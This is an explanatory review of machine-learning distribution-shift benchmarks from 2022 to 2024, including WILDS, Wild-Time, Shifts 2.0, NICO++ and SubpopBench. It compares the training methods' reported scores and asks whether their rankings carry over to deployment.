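# Distribution-shift benchmarks of 2022 to 2024 and how well they predict performance in deployment

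## What a distribution-shift benchmark measures

Researchers usually test a machine-learning model by measuring its accuracy on examples held out from training. This test assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out examples, but often they do not. For example, a hospital may change its laboratory equipment, or an ecologist may move a camera to another valley. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A distribution-shift benchmark is a public dataset that reproduces such differences so that researchers can compare how well training methods handle them.

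Suppose a supermarket chain trains a checkout camera to recognize fruit and vegetables. Each shop is a domain, or source of data. New photos from the shops that supplied the training photos are in-distribution (ID) data, and photos from any other shop are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The shift gap is a model's OOD accuracy minus its ID accuracy. If the camera names 95% of items correctly in the training shops and 83% in a new shop, its shift gap is -12 percentage points.

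### Kinds of shift

If X is the input (the photo) and Y is the label (the right name), the data follow a joint probability P(X, Y), which splits into P(X) times P(Y|X) or P(Y) times P(X|Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays put. The new shop has dim yellow lighting, so every photo looks different, but a lemon is still a lemon.
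- Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays put. The new shop sells far more mangoes, and the mangoes look the same as anywhere else.
- Concept shift, or Y|X shift, is a change in P(Y|X) itself. Many American shops sell orange sweet potatoes as "yams", a name that elsewhere belongs to a different tuber. The same photo now needs a different answer, and nothing in the pixels gives the local usage away.

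Real data mix these types of shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues note in *WILDS* (2020) that both illumination and the relative frequency of animals vary between wildlife cameras, so the same photos show both covariate and label shift. They also point to concept shift in medicine, for example when clinical procedures or diagnostic definitions change.

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset that isolates concept shift. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In the setup that *Fishr* (2021) describes, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape scores 75%. Each digit is also red or green. Green digits have a 90% chance of carrying the label "5 to 9" in one training domain and an 80% chance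 in the other, but only a 10% chance in the test domain. A rule based on color alone therefore scores about 85% in training, better than the shape rule, but about 10% in the test. The link between color and label is a spurious correlation, which helps on the training data but can fail or reverse elsewhere.

### Four training methods

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the model's average error over the pooled training data. On Colored MNIST, this favors the color rule. Domain generalization methods use the fact that the training data come from several domains to try to do better on unseen domains. Three methods recur in the benchmarks, though not all began as domain generalization methods.

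Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to minimize the error on whichever group of training examples currently has the largest error, rather than the average error. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared it with ordinary training on celebrity photos labeled by hair color, where blond men appeared in only 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The paper reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. With default settings, both methods reached 41.1%, because both networks fit the training photos almost perfectly and group DRO had almost no error left to reduce in any group. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents such a close fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

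Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST for invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that aims to learn a representation of the inputs on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Color fails that requirement because the best way to use it differs between the 90% and 80% domains. CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of their representations, without considering which classifier works best on them. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for a somewhat easier situation, in which the developer already has unlabeled data from the place where the model will be used.

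### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of domain generalization methods and no good way to compare them. Their inventors had tested them on different datasets and networks, often without stating how they chose the hyperparameters, the settings (such as the strength of a penalty) that a developer fixes before training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method under the same conditions.

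DomainBed contains seven image datasets. They are Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS (photos, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of objects), VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet, and Terra Incognita (wildlife photos from different camera locations). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. The average over the seven therefore mostly measures performance under changed inputs and reflects little concept shift.

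Each run holds one domain out for testing and trains on the rest, with 20 random draws of the hyperparameters. Somebody then has to choose among the 20 resulting models, and the choice is harder than it looks, because a real user has no labeled data from the place where the model will go. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a stated rule for this choice is incomplete. They compared three rules:

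- Training-domain validation keeps back part of each training domain and picks the model that does best on those parts together.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves each training domain out in turn and picks the settings that do best, on average, on the one left out.
- The oracle rule picks the model that does best on data from the test domain. They include it for reference and do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark.

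For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) ran fourteen methods, trained 58,000 models and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices. Under training-domain validation, ordinary training averaged 66.6% across the seven datasets, CORAL 67.5%, IRM 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. CORAL's average was the highest of all fourteen, 0.9 points above ordinary training, but no method's improvement was statistically significant. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL led ordinary training by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%), so the paper's headline claim that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three validation rules is slightly too strong.

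Two details help explain the near-tie. Many of the specialized methods add a penalty to ordinary training. With the penalty near zero, they behave like ordinary training, so a fair search over settings will rarely leave them far behind it. The network also mattered more than the method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average of ordinary training by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead.

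The rule for choosing hyperparameters could greatly change a single method's score. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 52.0% under training-domain validation and 67.7% under the oracle rule, while ordinary training scored 51.5% and 57.8%. Some IRM settings handled the misleading color cue better, but they could not be identified from the training domains. Even stating the rule may not solve the problem, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that information from the test data can still leak in under DomainBed's protocol.

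Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the datasets. They pointed out that a person who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. They suggested hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic subjects.

### WILDS

WILDS is a set of ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. Koh and colleagues assembled it with specialists in the relevant fields. Each dataset had to have a realistic split between training and test data, training data from several domains (so that a method had something to learn from), and a large drop in performance under the shift.

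Camelyon17 consists of small image patches from lymph-node slides of patients with breast cancer, and the model must predict whether a patch contains tumor. The slides come from five hospitals, and the test hospital supplies no training data. Earlier work on similar data suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

iWildCam holds about 203,000 photos from 323 motion-activated cameras. The model names the animal, out of 182 species, at cameras absent from the training set. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

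In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories from a satellite image. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, and the score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions. Average accuracy can hide large differences between regions. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a set of slides on WILDS by David, Kundaje and colleagues, gives 55.7% for the Americas and 32.3% for Africa.

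Koh and colleagues report these scores, all in percent:

| Dataset | Measure | ID, ordinary training | OOD, ordinary training | OOD, CORAL | OOD, IRM | OOD, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

Models trained in the ordinary way lose 22.9 points on Camelyon17, 16.0 on iWildCam and 16.3 on FMoW, but the FMoW figure measures something different. The first two are shift gaps in the strict sense, the difference between one model's scores on two sets of images, with the in-distribution score coming from held-out data from the training hospitals or cameras. Part of such a gap can arise because the test images are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting wheat heads in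 photos, which is harder if wheat grows more densely in the test region. For FMoW, they therefore kept the test images fixed and trained a second model with some data from the test period mixed in. The 16.3 points are the difference between the two models' scores on those images.

As in DomainBed, the specialized methods generally failed to improve on ordinary training across the ten datasets. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where the score depends on the demographic group with the worst results. Group DRO raised that score from 56.0% to 70.0%.

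### Score, drop and order

There is little reason to expect a deployed model to match its score in such a table, although this is the most direct of several forecasts someone deploying it might make from the table. For instance, a tumor detector that scores 70% on Camelyon17 may not be right 70% of the time at a new hospital. The Camelyon17 figure describes a single test hospital, and even there, the score of ordinary training varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

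The size of the drop on WILDS is also a poor forecast of how damaging a typical shift will be, because Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that did little harm. One omission that David and colleagues list is the change from day to night in driving scenes, which caused no substantial drop once the training set was diverse enough.

That leaves the order of the methods. Order is what a person needs when choosing how to train a model, and it could survive where the score and the drop do not: if every method loses 15 points at a new hospital, the best one is still the best. Ranking transfer is the case in which methods keep their benchmark order in real use, and whether it occurs is the main question in everything that follows. (If OOD accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with ID accuracy, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line, a user might get much of the order from ID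 data alone.)

Rank correlation puts a number on how far two orderings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to -1 for exactly reversed ones, with values near 0 for orders that have nothing to do with each other. Take five methods that finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in use. Spearman's formula starts from the difference d between each method's two ranks, here 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 if one ignores the signs. The squares add up to 4, and with n = 5 methods

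ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)) = 1 - 6(4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

The benchmark's winner is no longer the best method in use, even though the rank correlation is 0.8. If the order in use had been 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the correlation would also have been 0.8, but the winner would have stayed first. The coefficient treats all positions alike, while a user who adopts only one method cares mostly about the top. Chance also matters with so few methods. Of the 120 possible orderings of five methods, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ordering has a 1 in 15 chance of doing so. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. In DomainBed, the top two methods under training-domain validation were 0.3 points apart, and a user who picked the wrong one would hardly notice.

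On iWildCam, the four methods in the table rank, from best to worst, as CORAL, ordinary training, group DRO and IRM. On FMoW the first two swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8 with iWildCam. On Camelyon17 CORAL comes last, and the correlation with iWildCam is -0.2. Part of that disagreement may be noise. Ordinary training, group DRO and IRM are within about six points of one another on Camelyon17, and each has a standard deviation between training runs larger than that, so a new set of runs on the same data could reorder them.

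## Benchmarks that hold out a later time or an unseen site

Several WILDS datasets create a distribution shift by splitting the data according to where or when it was collected. Three benchmarks from 2022 applied the same idea to new data. Wild-Time holds out later years, Shifts 2.0 holds out hospitals and sailing conditions, and DrugOOD holds out laboratory experiments and kinds of molecule.

Shifts across time or between sites are appealing because researchers don't have to invent them. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST around the failure they hoped IRM would fix, whereas the changes in school hairstyles between 1970 and 2010 had nothing to do with any training method. This doesn't establish that the resulting rankings of methods are a better guide to real use.

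### Wild-Time

In *Wild-Time* (2022), Yao, Choi and colleagues assembled five datasets of dated examples. To show how a model can get worse over time, they cite one that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches. It performed very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted double the true incidence.

- Yearbook contains 37,189 portraits from American high schools, taken between 1930 and 2013. The model predicts whether the student is male or female.
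- FMoW-Time contains satellite images from the WILDS version of FMoW, and the task is the same.
- MIMIC-IV contains 270,617 hospital admissions at one American medical center, with codes for each patient's diagnoses and treatments. It supplies two tasks, predicting whether the patient will return within 15 days (readmission) and whether the patient will die in the hospital (mortality).
- HuffPost contains 63,907 headlines from the Huffington Post, which the model sorts into 11 news categories.
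- arXiv contains about 2.06 million titles from the preprint server of that name, which the model sorts into 172 subject categories.

Yao and colleagues evaluate models in two ways. Their primary evaluation, Eval-Fix, cuts each dataset at a single date. The model trains on the years before the cut, and its OOD score is the average of its scores in the years after it. They also give the score in the worst of those years. Ordinary training produced these results, in percent:

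| Task | Training years | Test years | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Mortality | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are accuracies except for mortality, which is scored by AUC because few patients die and a model could be accurate by predicting that everyone will live. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The paper is inconsistent about the year of the FMoW-Time split, so the table uses the years that match the paper's image counts.

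According to the paper's abstract, performance drops by an average of 20% from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. But the six drops in its Eval-Fix scores average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score.

Even these gaps are larger than someone who deploys a model on an arbitrary date should usually expect. Yao and colleagues tried every split from 40% training data and 60% test data to 80% and 20%, ran ordinary training on each, and kept the one with the largest gap. The effect on the ranking of methods is harder to judge, but if anything this rule should put ordinary training at a disadvantage, since it selects the dates at which ordinary training lost the most.

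For the *Wild-Time* datasets, Yao and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance and wanted changes to be gradual, because they considered sudden changes already covered by other benchmarks. The benchmark therefore covers slow drift, such as changes in news or clothing styles, and is of little use to a hospital that replaces all its scanners at once.

### A fixed cut and a rolling one

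The second evaluation, Eval-Stream, moves the cut forward through the data. On HuffPost, a model first trains on headlines from 2012 and faces those of 2013 to 2015. It then trains on the 2013 headlines and faces those of 2014 to 2016, and so on. If R(i, j) is the score in period j of a model whose training ended in period i, the overall score is the average of R(i, j) over all the stopping points i and, for each of them, the next K periods:

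Average = (1 / (|T| × K)) Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j), with j running from i + 1 to i + K.

Here |T| is the number of stopping points. K is 3 years for HuffPost, 6 for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and 10 for Yearbook.

Eval-Fix measures how a model's performance changes over time if nobody updates it. Eval-Stream measures performance over the next few years when the model's owner keeps updating it, a setting Yao and colleagues consider more realistic for some applications.

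### Thirteen methods on the yearbook photos

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with twelve other methods. Four come from continual learning, the study of models that learn from data arriving over time. Fine-tuning trains on each year's data in turn, so recent years have the most influence. EWC (elastic weight consolidation), SI (synaptic intelligence) and A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) do the same but add a safeguard against forgetting earlier years.

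Five more methods aim to learn features or predictions that hold across domains. CORAL, group DRO and IRM require training data divided into domains, but a run of dated photos has no natural boundaries, so Yao and colleagues treated overlapping windows of time as domains. With a two-year window, for example, the four training years of HuffPost would give three domains, with adjacent domains sharing a year. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, and LISA blends examples that have the same label but come from different domains.

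SimCLR and SwAV first learn image features without labels, so Yao and colleagues used them only on the two image datasets. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the network's parameters from several points in one training run.

For the Eval-Fix evaluation on Yearbook, Yao and colleagues set aside 10% of the photos from each year up to 1970 for the in-distribution test and trained on the remaining 14,901. They chose hyperparameters by cross-validation within the training years, so no later photo influenced the choice. They then scored each model on the photos from every later year and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

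SWA came first with an average of 84.3%, followed by LISA with 83.7% and fine-tuning with 82.0%. Ordinary training was seventh with 79.5%, and mixup was last with 76.7%. For the worst single year, fine-tuning scored highest with 69.6%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training.

This order is not very informative, because all thirteen averages lie within 7.6 points of one another and the score for ordinary training alone had a standard deviation of 6.2 points over its three runs. Models did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so difficulty did not simply increase with time. A benchmark that stopped in the mid-1980s would therefore have made the models look worse than one that ran to 2013.

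### No consistent winner

These are the average OOD scores under Eval-Fix on all six tasks, in percent:

| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
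| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| CORAL | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| Group DRO | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| IRM | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| SimCLR | 78.6 | 44.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SwAV | 78.4 | 44.9 | – | – | – | – |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

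No method beat ordinary training on more than three of the six tasks, and none beat it on FMoW-Time. Yao and colleagues conclude that no existing approach is consistently more robust to change over time than ordinary training, which agrees with the findings of DomainBed and WILDS.

The methods did differ on individual tasks, however. On arXiv, the four continual learning methods beat ordinary training by more than four points, with standard deviations of about one point or less. Yao and colleagues expected this, because the subject categories drift gradually and training on each year in turn fits the model more closely to the most recent titles.

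The two hospital tasks are the most useful for judging whether a ranking of methods on one task holds on another, because they use the same admissions and the same split. The four continual learning methods took the top four places for readmission and the bottom four of eleven for mortality. The rank correlation between the two orders, computed from the table, is -0.89, close to a complete reversal. A hospital that used the readmission results to choose a method for predicting deaths would have picked EWC, which ranked ninth for mortality.

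Noise cannot explain all of the reversal. Ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9.0 points on mortality, but CORAL beat fine-tuning there by 14.6 points, and those two methods had standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.9 on the leaderboard on Wild-Time's project page, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*. The difference between accuracy and AUC may account for part of the reversal. Even so, under a realistic shift, the methods ranked differently on two prediction tasks about the same patients.

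In January 2023, Yao and colleagues posted a revision that fixed unspecified issues in the satellite dataset and renamed it from FMoW to FMoW-Time. The leaderboard lists only the original thirteen methods, and its FMoW scores probably predate the correction. It gives ordinary training 52.0%, IRM 38.7% and group DRO 37.6%, compared with 54.1%, 45.0% and 43.9% in the revised paper. SwAV is fourth on the leaderboard but seventh in the revised paper. Ordinary training, SWA and mixup hold the first three places in both, so the correction did not change the main conclusion.

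### Shifts 2.0

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks to an existing collection of shifted datasets. One is to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain. The training and ID test scans come from Rennes, Bordeaux, Lyon and Best (in the Netherlands). A public OOD set contains 25 scans from Ljubljana, and a hidden one contains 74 from Lausanne. Researchers can test a model on the hidden set only by submitting the model. Malinin and colleagues chose this division to create a clear shift. The centers differ in their scanners, their image resolution and the guidelines their experts followed when marking lesions, so concept shift is possible as well as covariate shift.

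They compared two networks, the widely used U-Net and the newer UNETR, which is partly a transformer. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and ensembles, which average several models. The scores measure overlap with the experts' outlines, with an adjustment for how much lesion tissue a patient has:

| Model | ID centers | Ljubljana | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 67.6 | 49.3 | 55.8 |
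| U-Net with dropout | 63.9 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| UNETR | 69.3 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| U-Net with dropout, ensemble | 61.8 | 44.7 | 50.1 |
| UNETR ensemble | 71.4 | 53.5 | 59.5 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on which hospital is held out. A single U-Net loses 18.3 points in Ljubljana but 11.8 in Lausanne. The ranking of the models hardly changes, though. It is the same in Ljubljana as at the in-distribution centers, and in Lausanne only second and third place swap, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94.

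This result is much more encouraging than the one from the Wild-Time hospital data, but it comes from a different kind of comparison. Malinin and colleagues compared models that differ in network and in their use of dropout and averaging. They left out methods such as IRM because those methods need information about the shift during training. In DomainBed, too, a better network helped more than any change of training method. A user might therefore trust a benchmark's ranking of networks more than its ranking of domain generalization methods, although six closely related models are weak evidence for a general rule.

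Malinin and colleagues also measured whether a model assigns high uncertainty to its wrong predictions, since a clinician could then check those cases. For U-Nets with dropout, the ensemble was less accurate than a single model at both held-out hospitals but did better on a combined measure of accuracy and uncertainty. The better choice between them therefore depends partly on whether a person will review uncertain cases.

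The other new task is to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draft, the weather and the time since its last cleaning. The data are sensor readings from one ship over four years. Malinin and colleagues split them by wind speed, as a proxy for sea conditions that the sensors do not capture, and by time, because marine growth gradually slows the hull. Among single models, a neural network trained by variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter, had the lowest typical error on the shifted data, at 1,916 kilowatts. The highest was 2,366 kilowatts, from a proprietary symbolic model that is much less flexible than a neural network.

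The models ranked differently on an artificial test set. Malinin and colleagues used a physics model of the ship to generate power figures for combinations of conditions drawn evenly from the whole possible range. The symbolic model came first on this set, with an error of 1,213 kilowatts against 1,458 for the variational network. It still came last when the physics model supplied the power figures for the original, unevenly distributed conditions, so the artificial power figures alone do not explain the change.

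Malinin and colleagues describe a limit that applies to any recorded shift. Ships rarely sail fast in severe weather, so a model can learn a spurious correlation between the two, and a test on other records from the same ship will not expose it. This matters if captains' behavior changes, which it could because companies use such models to choose routes and speeds. A route planner could propose a combination of speed and weather that no captain in the records tried.

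### DrugOOD

*DrugOOD* (2022) tests models that predict how strongly a candidate drug molecule binds to its target. Its data come from ChEMBL, a large public collection of laboratory measurements. The benchmark can hold out whole assays (the experiments that produced the measurements), whole scaffolds (the core structures that related molecules share) or molecules of certain sizes.

Only the split by assay resembles the hospital and camera splits, because it follows how and where each measurement was made. Scaffold and size are properties of the molecule itself. Holding them out simulates a chemist moving on to a new family of compounds, which is a plausible use, but the benchmark's builder decides which families count as new.

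Unlike the other two benchmarks, DrugOOD makes that decision easy to change. It includes software that lets researchers generate new datasets by changing the settings. Its makers used it to produce 96 datasets that vary in domain type, measurement type and amount of label noise, and tested six OOD algorithms on them with several kinds of network. With so many related datasets, a researcher can check whether a method still leads when the same source is divided differently.

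### How closely a recorded shift resembles use

A recorded shift is realistic in that the change actually happened, with its parts occurring together as they would in practice. However, a user may face a different change, or the same change under different conditions.

Retraining is one reason that results from a fixed time cut may differ from performance in deployment. A newspaper that updated its headline classifier every January would never use a model from 2015 on the headlines of 2018. In FMoW-Time and both hospital tasks, accuracy falls as the test data move further from the training years, so regular updates should avoid part of the loss. Updates can also change which method is best. Under the fixed cut on FMoW-Time, four of the five methods that look for stable features or predictions beat every continual learning method. Yao and colleagues report that most Eval-Stream results agree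 with the fixed-cut results, but they list FMoW-Time among the datasets where continual learning did better. A fixed cut is still the right test for a model that won't be updated.

The other difficulty is that a held-out period or site is a single sample. Yearbook has about 21,000 test photos, enough to measure accuracy precisely, but they all come from one sequence of fashions. Repeating the training with three random seeds shows how much results vary by chance in training, but not how the methods would have ranked on a different four decades. Malinin and colleagues note that a model may do well on a fixed benchmark by luck and then fail in deployment, and they put more trust in findings that recur across several tasks.

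*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of the WILDS datasets iWildCam and FMoW, found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam. It also found that minor hyperparameter changes raised the baseline considerably, mainly on FMoW. A method's apparent lead over ordinary training may therefore partly reflect differences in tuning effort.

The code that Yao and colleagues released accepts any cutoff date, so users with dated records of their own can repeat the comparison at several dates and see whether the same method ranks near the top each time.

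## Benchmarks that recombine classes, backgrounds and subgroups

Researchers who hold out a hospital or a decade for testing can't choose what differs from the training data. They have more control if every example has two labels, one for what the model must predict and one for another attribute, such as the background of a photo. They can then choose which combinations go into the training set and which into the test set. For instance, they might train a model on photos of dogs on grass and in snow, then test it on photos of dogs in water. The same procedure works for text and molecules.

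Researchers can recombine classes, backgrounds and subgroups to change one factor at a time and see which methods still perform well. But they also choose how often each combination occurs, and the mix in deployment may be very different.

### NICO++

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) contains about 232,400 photos in 80 categories, such as wolves, sunflowers and bicycles. All categories share ten contexts, which serve as the domains: grass, water, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each category also has ten contexts of its own, such as an action or a camera angle. The team found the photos by typing phrases like "dog sitting on grass" into search engines, and kept those on which two annotators agreed.

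Zhang and colleagues criticized PACS, VLCS and Office-Home for having only four domains each, and DomainNet for having only six. With so few, researchers usually hold out one domain at a time, as in DomainBed. The team calls this a compromise because a deployed model has to work in many different surroundings. In the standard NICO++ test, a model trains on four contexts and is tested on two others, and three such rounds cover the six contexts the team had released.

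They also wanted large changes in the images but little concept shift. Let ε_train and ε_test be a model's error rates in the training and test domains. C is the size of the covariate shift, from 0 for identical image distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. L is the share of images that the labeling rules of the two domains would label differently, measured in whichever domain makes it larger. Then

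ε_test ≥ L - C - ε_train.

If L is much larger than C, no training method can avoid errors in the test domain. Zhang and colleagues estimate L at 0.537 and C at 0.325 for PACS, so even a model with no training errors would get at least 21% of the test images wrong. For NICO++ they estimate L at 0.192 and C at 0.338, which sets no such limit.

The estimates of L are doubtful, however. Nobody can observe the labeling rules directly, so Zhang and colleagues approximated them with models trained on each domain. If a model trained on photos misclassifies a sketch of a dog, the error counts as a difference between the labeling rules, although the right label is "dog" in both domains. Much of the concept shift they find in PACS may therefore be the models' failure to generalize.

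In the standard test of 20 methods, EoA (ensemble of averages) came first with an average of 79.2%, followed by SWAD with 78.9%. Both average a network's parameters during training, much like SWA. CORAL was fourth with 78.6%. Group DRO, IRM and ordinary training were twelfth, fourteenth and fifteenth, all within 0.2 points of one another. A model trained on photos from the test contexts reached 89.3%, so even the best method was 10.1 points below what was possible.

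EoA beats ordinary training by only 1.9 points, but the gap is unlikely to be due to the random seed. Ordinary training had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.10 points on NICO++, compared with 0.82 on PACS. The ranking is therefore more repeatable than most in the earlier benchmarks, at least on the same photos.

Zhang and colleagues then changed how they combined categories and contexts. In both of the new tests, the contexts differ from category to category, and two of them supply most of a category's training photos. In the random version, a context can go with one category in training and another in the test, which allows spurious correlations. The compositional version rules these out for the dominant contexts by keeping them out of the test. These are the scores of the eleven methods that took all three tests, in percent:

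| Method | Standard | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoA | 79.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| SWAD | 78.9 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| SagNet | 78.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| StableNet | 78.3 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| JiGen | 78.2 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| FACT | 78.1 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary training | 77.4 | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| MMLD | 77.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| RSC | 77.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| AdaClust | 75.9 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| MixStyle | 71.0 | 73.5 | 77.0 |

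The rank correlation with the standard test, computed from the unrounded scores, is 0.55 for the random version and 0.42 for the compositional one. SagNet, which trains a network to rely less on image style, drops from third in the standard test to last in the random version. EoA comes first in the standard test, second in the random version and first in the compositional one. A user who adopted the winner of the standard test would have done well in the other two, but the rest of the standard ranking is a much poorer guide to them.

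### SubpopBench

In some benchmarks, certain combinations are rare in training rather than absent. Waterbirds, a widely used dataset, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The largest of the four combinations of bird and background makes up 73.0% of the 4,795 training images, while the smallest has 56 images. A model can do well on average by relying on the background and still fail on most water birds shown on land.

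Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, built a benchmark called SubpopBench to find out which kinds of subgroup shift existing methods can handle. They split each input x into core features, which determine the label y (the bird's shape), and an attribute a, which does not (the background). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] × P(y).

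The first factor stays the same between training and test. The other two can change, which leads to four basic types of shift:

- Under spurious correlation (SC), an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test.
- Under attribute imbalance (AI), some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- Under class imbalance (CI), some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Under attribute generalization (AG), some attributes appear only in the test.

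Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and repeated the best one with three seeds. Their main results assume that neither the training nor the validation data has attribute labels, which they consider the hardest and most realistic case. Without these labels, methods designed to balance subgroups have to balance classes instead.

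The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, for four of the algorithms on eight of the datasets. CelebA contains the celebrity photos that Sagawa and colleagues used. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The other datasets are photo collections, including a version of NICO++.

| Dataset | Types of shift | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CRT | DFR |
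|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SC, AI, CI | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | SC, CI | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert | AI, CI | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | AI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | AI | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| ImageNetBG | AG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | AG | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| NICO++ | AI, CI, AG | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
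| Average of all 12 | | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

The algorithms helped considerably under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that there has been no progress on attribute generalization is slightly too strong, because ReWeightCRT, a variant of CRT, scored 33.1% on Living17, 5.4 points above ordinary training.

DFR and CRT had the highest averages. Both train the whole network, then retrain only its last layer, the classifier, on balanced data. To see why this helped, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the classifier and the earlier layers separately. Balancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It didn't help under attribute imbalance, where balancing the training of the earlier layers gained 1.1 points. Neither step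 helped under attribute generalization. Retraining the classifier can only change the weights given to features that the network has already learned.

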